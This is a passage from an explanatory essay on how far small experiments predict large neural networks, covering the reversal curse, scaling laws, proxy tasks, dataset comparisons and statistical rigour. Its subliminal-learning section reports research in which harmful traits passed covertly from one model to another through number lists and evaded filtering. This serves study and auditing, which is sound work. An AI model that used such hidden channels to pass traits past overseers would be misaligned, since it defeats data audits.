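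In 12 language models with up to 7 billion weights, disabling function-vector heads harmed learning from ten examples more than disabling induction heads did. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both kinds mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have given the wrong idea of the larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt trace most of the earlier disagreement to the use of a different measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th word fragments of a text. In most of the larger models, that measure depends more on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three more models, although the two with unusual architectures relied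 more on induction heads than the standard one did.

The gradient-descent construction still explains how a network with fixed weights can learn a new rule from its input, and it describes small transformers trained on regression very accurately. For language models, it remains only a possible explanation. Function-vector heads are compatible with it, since some learning procedure could produce a code for the task, but the ablations don't show that this procedure is gradient descent.

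### Facts that models can't reverse

Language models can use a statement in the prompt in some ways that they can't use the same statement in their training data. If the prompt says that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, a model can tell you who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models usually can't answer such a question when the statement was in their training data instead.

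They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions and paired them at random. (As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, this kept the facts from clashing with anything a model already knew.) They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The results for the largest GPT-3 model were:

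| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Varied wording, which helped so much with invented biographies, didn't help here, and neither did larger models, other training settings or a much bigger dataset. When twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes were given a description, they showed no significant difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random name from the dataset. In 11 of them the right name was slightly less likely. Even a weakly stored reverse fact should have made the right name at least a little more likely, so the failure was more complete than the accuracies show.

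Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

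Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, offered an explanation based on a model so simple that it reads one word and predicts the next. Each word is a fixed vector, and the score for y following x is

$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^{\top}\Theta\,y$$

where Θ is the matrix that the model learns. If every word has a dimension to itself, Θ is just a table with a row for each first word and a column for each second word. Training on "Tom, Mary" raises the entry in Tom's row and Mary's column and lowers the others in Tom's row. A question that starts with Mary depends on Mary's row, which hasn't changed.

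Zhu and colleagues prove that much the same happens when the words are random vectors in enough dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, such vectors overlap so little that an update raising the forward score by 1 raises the reverse score by only about 0.0002 on average. Their theorem compares the losses over the whole of training. With high probability,

$$\frac{L_{\text{reverse}}(t)}{L_{\text{reverse}}(0)}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{L_{\text{train}}(t)}{L_{\text{train}}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

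and ε can be as small as we like if there are enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stays above 93% of its own. This holds even though the model sees every other pair in both orders, just as Berglund's extra facts did.

This explanation fits the experiment, in which the right name gained no probability. But the toy model fails to reverse facts partly because it can hardly generalise. With nearly perpendicular vectors, it is close to a lookup table, and learning one pair has almost no effect on its predictions for any other. Real language models generalise in many ways, including from one wording of a fact to another, so we still need to know why they don't generalise from a fact to its reverse. Zhu and colleagues bring the analysis closer to real models by extending it to one-layer transformers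 with trainable word vectors, under further assumptions, and by running experiments with multi-layer transformers. They also derive from the same asymmetry that a model that learns "A implies B" and "B implies C" separately should struggle to get from A to C unless it writes down the intermediate step.

According to the theory, the reversal curse comes from combining one-directional data with next-word prediction, so changing either should help, and it does. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training objective instead. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored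 about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so a cleaner comparison is that a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 points.

The evidence on recent models is thinner. In 2025, LLaDA's developers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on lines of Chinese poetry. LLaDA is a language model that fills in hidden words in any order. GPT-4o was much better at giving the next line than the previous one, while LLaDA did almost equally well at both and beat GPT-4o at giving the previous line. So the effect was still present in a leading left-to-right model of the time. Berglund's controlled tests used GPT-3 and Llama-1, which are now very old, so we can't use them to judge how large the effect is in the models of 2026.

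Newer models can also work around the problem. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can list likely celebrities, recall their mothers in the forward direction and find the match, since it can easily reverse a statement that is already in its context. It can also search the web. A correct answer therefore no longer shows that training stored the fact in both directions. To test this, researchers would have to train a current model on invented facts in one order, then ask about them in the reverse order without allowing intermediate reasoning.

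### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that they found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Harmful tendencies spread this way too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

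They also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one very small gradient step Δ_T towards some goal. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs whatever. Let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs have shifted by JΔ_T, so with a squared-error loss the student's step is

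$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Since the teacher's step lowered the teacher's own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, the teacher's step is (1, 2) in some tiny unit, and an unrelated output changes by +1 per unit of the first weight and −1 per unit of the second. The teacher's output shifts by 1 − 2 = −1. To imitate it, the student moves in proportion to (−1, 1). This moves the first weight the wrong way, but the overall step still points towards the teacher, because (−1 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 1. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, its outputs would respond differently to weight changes, so the two factors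 of J would no longer match and this sum could be negative.

Cloud and colleagues tested this in small networks using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each network had three extra outputs besides the usual ten for the digits. The teacher learned to classify digits with the ten outputs, and the extra three were left untrained. The student then learned to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. It then classified more than half of real digits correctly, although its training included no digits or labels. This worked only when the student and teacher started with the same weights.

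All 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so when the teacher's hidden layers changed as it learned to recognise digits, its extra outputs changed too. To reproduce those extra outputs, the student had to change its own hidden layers in a similar way. Its ten digit outputs still had their starting weights, but these were close enough to the teacher's to work with the changed hidden layers. If the student had started with different weights, its hidden units would have had different roles from the teacher's.

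Transfer between language models also depended on shared starting weights. Traits generally didn't pass between different base models, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

### Is the theorem's mechanism the one at work?

The theorem covers a single tiny step, while the students took many larger ones. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher prompted to love owls had the same weights as the original model. Under Dherin's result, that prompt can be treated as a change of weights, but the change differs at every position in the text, and the theorem requires the same change throughout. The theorem also guarantees only the direction of the student's step, not that the effect will be large enough to notice.

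Several follow-up studies have tried to find out what else the effect depends on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), it reports that the effect is strongest when the added matrices have intermediate rank (a measure of their capacity) and disappears when all the weights are trained. If so, the result is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which covers training that updates all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* also cites a later study that found the effect at every rank once the learning rate and amount of data were tuned for each, so some of the pattern may have come from using the same settings for every rank.

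Results for optimisers conflict in a similar way. One study found that Adam passes on the trait but plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't, which is again the opposite of what someone might expect from a theorem about plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Steering* produced a stronger effect by adding a fixed direction to the teacher's internal numbers instead of prompting it, and found that plain gradient descent could then be enough to pass on the trait. These disagreements are mostly about the size of the effect, which the theorem doesn't cover.

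The condition that student and teacher share starting weights has held up better, though not in every case. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two link a trait to the same slight shifts in the numbers only if they have the same internal structures, which networks with different starting weights don't develop. It adds that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which suggests that the signal isn't in their meaning.

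*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the condition more directly by changing the route a trait takes through the network. When the trait passed through a random readout of the inner layers, the student with the teacher's starting weights acquired more of it than a student with different weights in all 16 trials, but the amounts were tiny (0.048 against 0.016). When the trait was a preference for a single word and passed through the vocabulary table the models shared, both students acquired much more of it (0.53 and 0.63). Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for every trait, and a developer can't rule out subliminal learning just by choosing a student from a different base model.

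Of the three theories, the one about reversal has the best support in language models, because researchers changed the relevant conditions in the models themselves and accuracy rose by tens of percentage points. Removing the shared starting point in subliminal learning had mixed results, which suggests that the theorem describes one of several ways this learning can happen. To test the in-context learning theory the same way, researchers would first have to find the small linear model that a pretrained network is thought to train, and then block its updates.

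## Can small training runs predict which design works better at large scale?

Developers of large models often choose between two designs when they cannot train both at full size. Instead, they train a small version of each and hope that the design that performs better will also do so at full size.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models falls smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. The scaling law most often fitted to this fall, in the notation of Lourie and colleagues, is

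$$\mathcal{L}(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here p is the number of weights and d is the number of word fragments, or *tokens*, in the training data. The *irreducible error* ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. If ι is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many weights halves the second term. Researchers estimate the five constants by training models of several sizes on various amounts of data and fitting the formula to their losses.

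The computing c needed for training is roughly 6pd operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less data. Minimising the loss for a given c gives the best split:

$$a=\frac{\kappa}{\iota+\kappa}:\qquad p\propto c^{a},\qquad d\propto c^{1-a},\qquad \mathcal{L}-\epsilon\propto c^{-a\iota}$$

If ι and κ are equal, a is one half, so weights and data should both grow as the square root of the budget.

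This seemed to let researchers choose between designs without much compute. They could fit a scaling law to small runs of each design, extend both curves to the planned size, and build whichever design had the lower predicted loss.

### Two studies with conflicting advice

The two best-known studies disagreed about how to split computing between more weights and more data. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) report that the best number of weights grew as c^0.73 according to Kaplan and colleagues, but as c^0.50 according to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), where c is the amount of computing. With 100 times the computing, the best choice would be 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much data by Kaplan's estimate, but ten times as much of each by Hoffmann's. Later work has supported Hoffmann's estimate, and Lourie and colleagues say that several early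 language models were trained on too little data because of Kaplan's.

Much of the conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results came from choices that mainly affect small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layer when they counted weights. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this omits 93.5% of the weights in a model with 5 million, but only 8.4% in one with 902 million. From the smaller model to the larger, the full count grows 174-fold and Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold, so Kaplan's count greatly overstates the growth. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents close to Kaplan's. According to Lourie and colleagues, *Resolving Discrepancies* also attributes the conflict to how long the learning rate took to rise at the start of training,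 and to whether hyperparameters were tuned separately for each model size.

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provided analysis code. Li and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to their own models, which had between 12 million and 1 billion weights. When they used only the models with up to about 100 million weights, the predicted best ratio of data to weights changed greatly. Lourie and colleagues cite this paper to support the view that scaling laws based on models of that size or smaller are unreliable.

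An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022), had hinted that small models could work. It found scaling laws for some language tasks starting from models with just 10,000 weights, but only after careful tuning and repeated runs.

### Hundreds of settings for each size

In a paper posted in August 2026 and revised that October, Lourie and colleagues argue that the small models in earlier studies were badly tuned. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights on educational web pages, in more than 3,800 runs. For each run they drew seven hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights. They then fitted laws to the best results from models with 4 million to 34 million weights and checked the laws' predictions on larger models.

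With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A law based on the full search predicted the best loss at 268 million weights to within about 0.005 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

Other choices affected how precise the law was, but not whether it appeared. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, yet the law was recognisable without it. Six ways of counting weights all gave reasonable laws. This is consistent with the explanation of the conflict between Kaplan and Hoffmann, because a law can predict loss well and still estimate the best split poorly. The loss changes little near that split, so a slight error in the fit can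 move the estimate a long way.

Small models need such a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore gives a 28% chance of finding one this good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The 0.1-bit margin is loose, at about 20 times the scaling law's error at 268 million weights.

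The number of hyperparameters that matter also falls with size. Near the best settings, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and γ is the number of directions in which the bowl curves noticeably. The chance that a random setting lands within a distance r of the bottom is proportional to r^γ, while the extra loss there is proportional to r². If we ignore the noise from random seeds, the best of M random settings therefore misses the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to

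$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

For the largest models in the study, γ fell to about one. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 14 runs with γ = 1 do as well as 100 runs with γ = 2 or 858 runs with γ = 3. They recommend searching thoroughly at small sizes, where runs are cheap, and making only slight adjustments at large ones. (Methods such as μP can help carry the settings over.)

Comparing two designs at 4 million weights by trying 16 settings for each may show only which design happened to get better settings. Some of the small experiments that misidentified the better design for large models may have misidentified it for small ones too.

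### How far the curves can reach

The law in this study held for a model eight times as large as any it was fitted to. Longer extrapolations were much less reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error, ε, varied widely. As models and datasets grow, the other two terms shrink and ε makes up most of the predicted loss, so comparing two designs at large scale mostly means comparing two poorly estimated values of ε.

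Suppose design A has a loss of 0.80 + 0.40r^(−0.2) and design B has a loss of 0.78 + 0.43r^(−0.2), where r is the computing budget divided by that of the largest small run. At r = 1, A has the lower loss, 1.20 compared with 1.21. At r = 1,000, B has the lower loss, 0.89 compared with 0.90. But if the estimate of B's constant term, ε, were 0.02 too low, A would still be ahead at r = 1,000. Small runs might not reveal that error, because slight changes in the other constants can largely make up for it.

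Using larger models doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used a standard method to fit a scaling law to each of four sets of training runs from earlier papers, including one for Meta's Llama 3. They then looked for other values of the constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest budget in the data, the fits gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

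### A test with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to answer. The original transformer of 2017 normalises after adding each layer's output to the residual stream (*post-norm*). Later designs normalise the input to each layer instead (*pre-norm*). An influential comparison in 2019 favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plentiful data. The debate ended in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

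For pre-norm, Lourie and colleagues tried 128 settings each for models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million weights. Post-norm is harder to tune, so they tried 511, 512 and 128 settings at those sizes, respectively. The compute needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size, because larger models are also trained on more data. One run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. All 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion weights, and the 256 largest account for four of those.

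Before comparing the designs, they used four diagnostics to check the assumptions behind the method:

| Question | What they checked | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the search thorough enough? | Whether the best losses are spread as a bowl-shaped surface would produce | Yes | Yes, but only for a smaller share of the best settings |
| Will larger models be easier to tune? | Whether more settings come close to the best loss as size grows | Clearly | Slightly, with many settings still clustered at a worse loss |
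| Does loss still reflect ability? | Whether models with equal loss score equally on test questions | Yes | Yes, on the same curve |
| Do scaling laws appear? | Whether laws fitted at the two smaller sizes predict losses at the largest | Very well | Reasonably well |

Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested, so the researchers chose it. Their extrapolation to larger sizes depended on an assumption about irreducible error. If each design had its own irreducible error, the curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead, but if the designs shared one, pre-norm stayed ahead.

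The test is encouraging, but it would be much more convincing if the answer hadn't been known beforehand. Researchers who know which design should win can easily give too much weight to the assumption that favours it. Someone with the same results in 2018 would have had good reason to worry about the curves that cross. The finding that post-norm is harder to tune is more secure, because post-norm had four times as many settings at the two smaller sizes and still did worse on the diagnostics. A stronger test would apply the method to an open question and publish the prediction before training the large models.

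### Artificial tasks in place of language

Testing a design on an artificial task can take even less compute than training a small language model, but the task has to require the same abilities as modeling language. In one popular task, *associative recall*, the model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", then sees "B" and has to answer "3".

Designers used this recall task to evaluate *gated convolutions*, an alternative to attention that needs less computation. Attention compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Gated convolutions combine tokens using multiplication and filters that are learned in training and then fixed. They solved the task perfectly for most text lengths, which suggested that they might match attention on real text.

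In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models, some using attention and others gated convolutions, and found that attention did better. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that complete a pair of words found earlier in the text, such as "Rice" the second time "Tim Rice" appears. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million weights outperformed a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

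The old task had not revealed the problem because each sequence contained only one question, always in the same place, and few symbols were used. Real text often requires many recalls at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues put several questions in each sequence and used 8,192 symbols, the gap appeared. Attention models with a width of 64 solved the new task at every length up to 512. Gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only if they were at least as wide as the sequence was long. A fixed filter combines tokens at fixed distances and can't adjust when the distance to the matching pair changes from one text to the next.

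Arora and colleagues then checked this explanation in language models. They took a simple gated convolution with about 350 million weights and added attention to three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) fell from 11.0 to 9.5, close to the 9.4 of a full attention model. Adding attention at random positions instead raised perplexity to 12.9. This comparison is strong evidence that the convolutions had lacked recall in particular, not just attention in general.

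However, Arora and colleagues designed the better task after seeing the language models fail. It is harder to show that such tasks can predict how new designs will rank. In 2024, Michael Poli and colleagues tested this using small tasks such as recall and compression, and more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Designs that scored better on the tasks tended to reach lower perplexity with the same amount of computation.

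A training procedure that works on small networks can also fail on larger ones. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Networks with less than 10–20% of their original weights could match the full network's accuracy. They called these smaller networks *winning tickets* because the surviving weights seemed to have had lucky starting values. But the procedure failed on deeper networks trained on ImageNet. In 2019, they and two colleagues got it to work there by resetting the weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. Large networks therefore also contain small ones that train well, but finding them took a short period of training as well as lucky starting values.

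Greydanus also studied winning tickets, using MNIST-1D, the dataset of artificial one-dimensional digits described at the start. It is meant to let researchers repeat and vary such experiments with little compute. The surviving weights were next to one another more often than expected by chance, which suggests that removing weights had given a plain network some of the structure of a convolutional one. MNIST-1D is well suited to finding and testing explanations like this, but it can't reveal problems that appear only in deep networks.

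### Changing the data instead of the model

So far, comparing designs in small training runs has worked best when the difference between them has a cause that persists as models grow, such as fixed filters being unable to adapt to the text. It can also work when researchers tune both designs thoroughly and the target scale is no more than about ten times larger. Slight differences in loss aren't reliable enough to choose a design when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

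Comparing training data is harder than comparing model designs because models trained on different data can have the same loss and be good at different things. When models train on the same data, equal loss generally means roughly equal ability, even if their architectures differ. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for changes to the model. To compare datasets, researchers usually have to measure abilities directly, and small models may have few abilities to measure.

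Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small runs choose the better dataset. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds. Each dataset's score was its average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. The ranking at 150 million weights correctly predicted the winner at a billion for about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the computing. Guessing would get 50%. With 300 possible pairs, this still leaves about 60 wrong choices, though many are probably between datasets of similar quality. (For some datasets, accuracy at a billion weights varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.)

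Ranking datasets at a single model size can't detect a *crossover*, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. Scaling laws could in principle, but none of the eight fitting methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried chose better datasets than single-size ranking did with the same amount of computing. Small runs could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a tiny fraction of the computing needed for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

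A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong whichever dataset it trained on, but the probability it gives to the right answer can still differ from one dataset to another. Using that probability, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the computing. The accuracy of these predictions rose from little better than chance to about 80% on two sets of programming problems, but stayed close to chance on two sets of mathematics problems.

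Hyperparameters can also change which dataset looks better in a small run. Researchers often train on every dataset with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but developers of large models tune the settings to the dataset they have chosen. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-weight model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

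They explain the reversal by looking at a single gradient step. If g is the gradient on the training data, and g_val and H are the gradient and curvature of the loss on the validation text, the validation loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The first term measures how well training on the data moves the model in a useful direction, and the second measures how much overshooting raises the loss. Suppose the loss changes by −η + 4η² with one dataset and by −0.9η + 2η² with another. At η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more (by 0.0096 against 0.0088), but at η = 0.1, the second does (by 0.07 against 0.06).

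Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. This trains the models badly, but their ranking of 23 datasets nearly matched that of billion-weight models tuned separately for each dataset (rank correlation above 0.95). They also prove that the method works for sufficiently wide random-feature models, which are toy networks that don't learn their own features. The theorem makes the result less surprising, but the experiments are better evidence about language models, which do learn features.

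Lourie and colleagues recommend tuning small models as well as possible because they want to know the lowest loss each design can reach. Wang and colleagues deliberately train small models with a poor learning rate, which is compatible with that advice because they want only to rank datasets. The ranking depends on the validation text, which in their main comparison came from the Pile, a large mixed collection. Developers who care most about mathematics or programming may need to redo the ranking with that kind of text.

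## What standards of rigour should a small result meet?

Several of the mistakes described so far could have been prevented fairly easily. For example, people credited batch normalisation with reducing a shift that nobody had measured, and early scaling studies relied on badly tuned small models. Experiments and theorems go wrong in different ways, so they need different precautions.

### Before the first run

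Researchers who state a prediction in advance can't fit their explanation to the result. The prediction should name the measure, the direction and rough size of the effect, and a result that would count against the claim. Without a prediction, a researcher can try several measures and report only the one that worked, which weakens the evidence just as reporting one toy set-up out of ten does.

A control is useful only if its result could count against the explanation. The untrained transformers that Deutch and colleagues used met this standard, because their high scores showed that the measure couldn't detect learning from a prompt.

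Researchers also need to tune every arm of a comparison with equal effort, or they may credit a new design with the benefits of a longer search. According to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Melis and colleagues found that a series of published improvements came from better tuning rather than better architecture. With equal tuning, the best results came from the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997. Giving each arm the same number of trials is a reasonable start, but can still be unfair to a design with fewer good settings, such as the post-norm transformer. If researchers report how the best result improves with the number of trials, readers can judge whether a longer search might have reversed the ranking.

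### How many seeds are enough?

With too few random seeds, researchers may mistake chance variation for an effect or miss a real one. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ of one point, and we want to detect a true difference Δ of half a point. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm gives

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 1}{0.25}\approx 63$$

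The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a difference of this size. Researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs, and correcting for this raises the answer to 64.

The difference between two averages of 64 runs has a standard deviation of √(2/64), or about 0.18 points. To pass the test, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 0.35. If the true difference is 0.5, it passes about 80% of the time with 64 runs per arm, but only about 11% of the time with five. With five runs, the measured difference typically has to exceed a full point to pass, so researchers who find the effect will probably report it as at least twice its true size.

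Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models by reward, uses a standard deviation of 5 points. At that level, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes about 99, which almost nobody runs. The standard deviation in the formula has to be measured across independent training runs, not across steps within one run.

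*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) initially used too few seeds to compare a new training method with its baselines in one noisy environment. The test with five seeds found no significant difference, but a simulation then showed that it would have detected even a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time. Fifteen seeds would raise that to 84%, and the test with fifteen seeds did find a significant difference from every baseline.

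A test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that two versions perform equally well. To show that, researchers can choose a margin too small to matter and check that the whole plausible range for the difference lies inside it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) develops this approach using a small network that other researchers had trained from 1,000 seeds. In the half-point example, even with 64 runs per arm, the 95% range extends about 0.35 points either side of the measured difference, so researchers could call the two versions equal to within half a point only if that difference was below about 0.15.

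The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory to one without. Detecting a five-point gap would take 43 seeds with a graded score, but 369 if the researchers recorded only whether each run had learned the task, because a yes-or-no result discards most of the information. More seeds don't help with every claim. To show that a result holds on new maps, researchers need to test on more maps.

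### Getting by with fewer runs

Researchers rarely know σ beforehand. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation from them, and then calculating how many runs the full experiment needs. The result will be rough, because with ten runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the calculation gives 64 runs, the experiment could need anywhere from about 30 to 200.

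Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing them, which means giving both arms the same seed and data order, then analysing the difference within each pair. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes this for experiments with only about three seeds. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.75, about 18 pairs give the same statistical power as 64 unpaired runs per arm. But a shared seed may add little correlation between the scores of two quite different architectures, because their starting weights don't correspond.

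A few runs can be enough to show a large effect. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) studies pretraining, where repeating every run at every size would take too much compute, so the researchers ran three seeds at one small size. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.30 standard errors either way, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, but the improvement over the standard model was still clearly significant.

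*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) used three seeds and counted a difference only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation. Several differences that had looked decisive with a single seed failed this test, including some that would have made the paper stronger. It reports them as null results and notes that three seeds can rule out only a large effect.

### What else varies between runs

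Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation in benchmark results. On five tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule, they varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. The random choice of examples in the data caused the most variance. Many researchers vary only the starting weights, which generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times, and randomness in the search caused about as much variance as the starting weights.

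Varying only the starting weights gives a false sense of precision, because all the runs share the same lucky or unlucky data and settings. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred runs estimate the mean only about as precisely as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in practice. Runs that varied only the starting weights were equivalent to at most two fully independent runs on any task. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was equivalent to between 2 and 100, depending on the task, and took 21 hours instead of 1,070. Artificial data makes this kind of variation easier still, because researchers can generate a new dataset for every run.

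They also simulated how researchers decide that one method beats another. Comparing single runs wrongly declared a winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements worth having. They recommend estimating how often method A would beat method B in a random pair of runs, and requiring both a figure of at least 75% and statistical significance. This reduced false wins to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%. In the half-point example, the better version would win only 64% of the time, so 64 runs per arm could establish an improvement that is too small to count under this rule.

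### Where the effect stops

An average can hide what happened in the individual runs. If half of the runs score 90% and the other half 10%, the average is 50%, which no run came near. Researchers should therefore report the range of scores, or every score if there are only a few runs. They should also report the range of settings in which they saw the effect, since a reader may otherwise assume that it holds everywhere.

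Looking for settings where the effect vanishes is better still, because it guards against mistaking a special case for a general rule and tests whether the explanation correctly predicts where the effect will stop. Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were active and found that superposition disappeared where the simple calculation suggests it should. In the two-layer example from the alchemy talk, Rahimi and Recht could have tested whether the condition number was the main cause by running it with an A that stretched space almost equally in every direction.

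Researchers who want to make claims about large networks should also test their result in at least one setting closer to those networks, for example by adding a nonlinear function, using real text or testing a small pretrained model. Otherwise they may mistake a property of the toy model for a property of neural networks. Researchers who plan to extrapolate a scaling law can use the diagnostics of Lourie and colleagues for this purpose. Testing two such settings is much better than testing one, because it can show whether the effect shrinks as the setting becomes more realistic. The importance of induction heads, for example, shrank in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models.

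### Correct theorems and relevant ones

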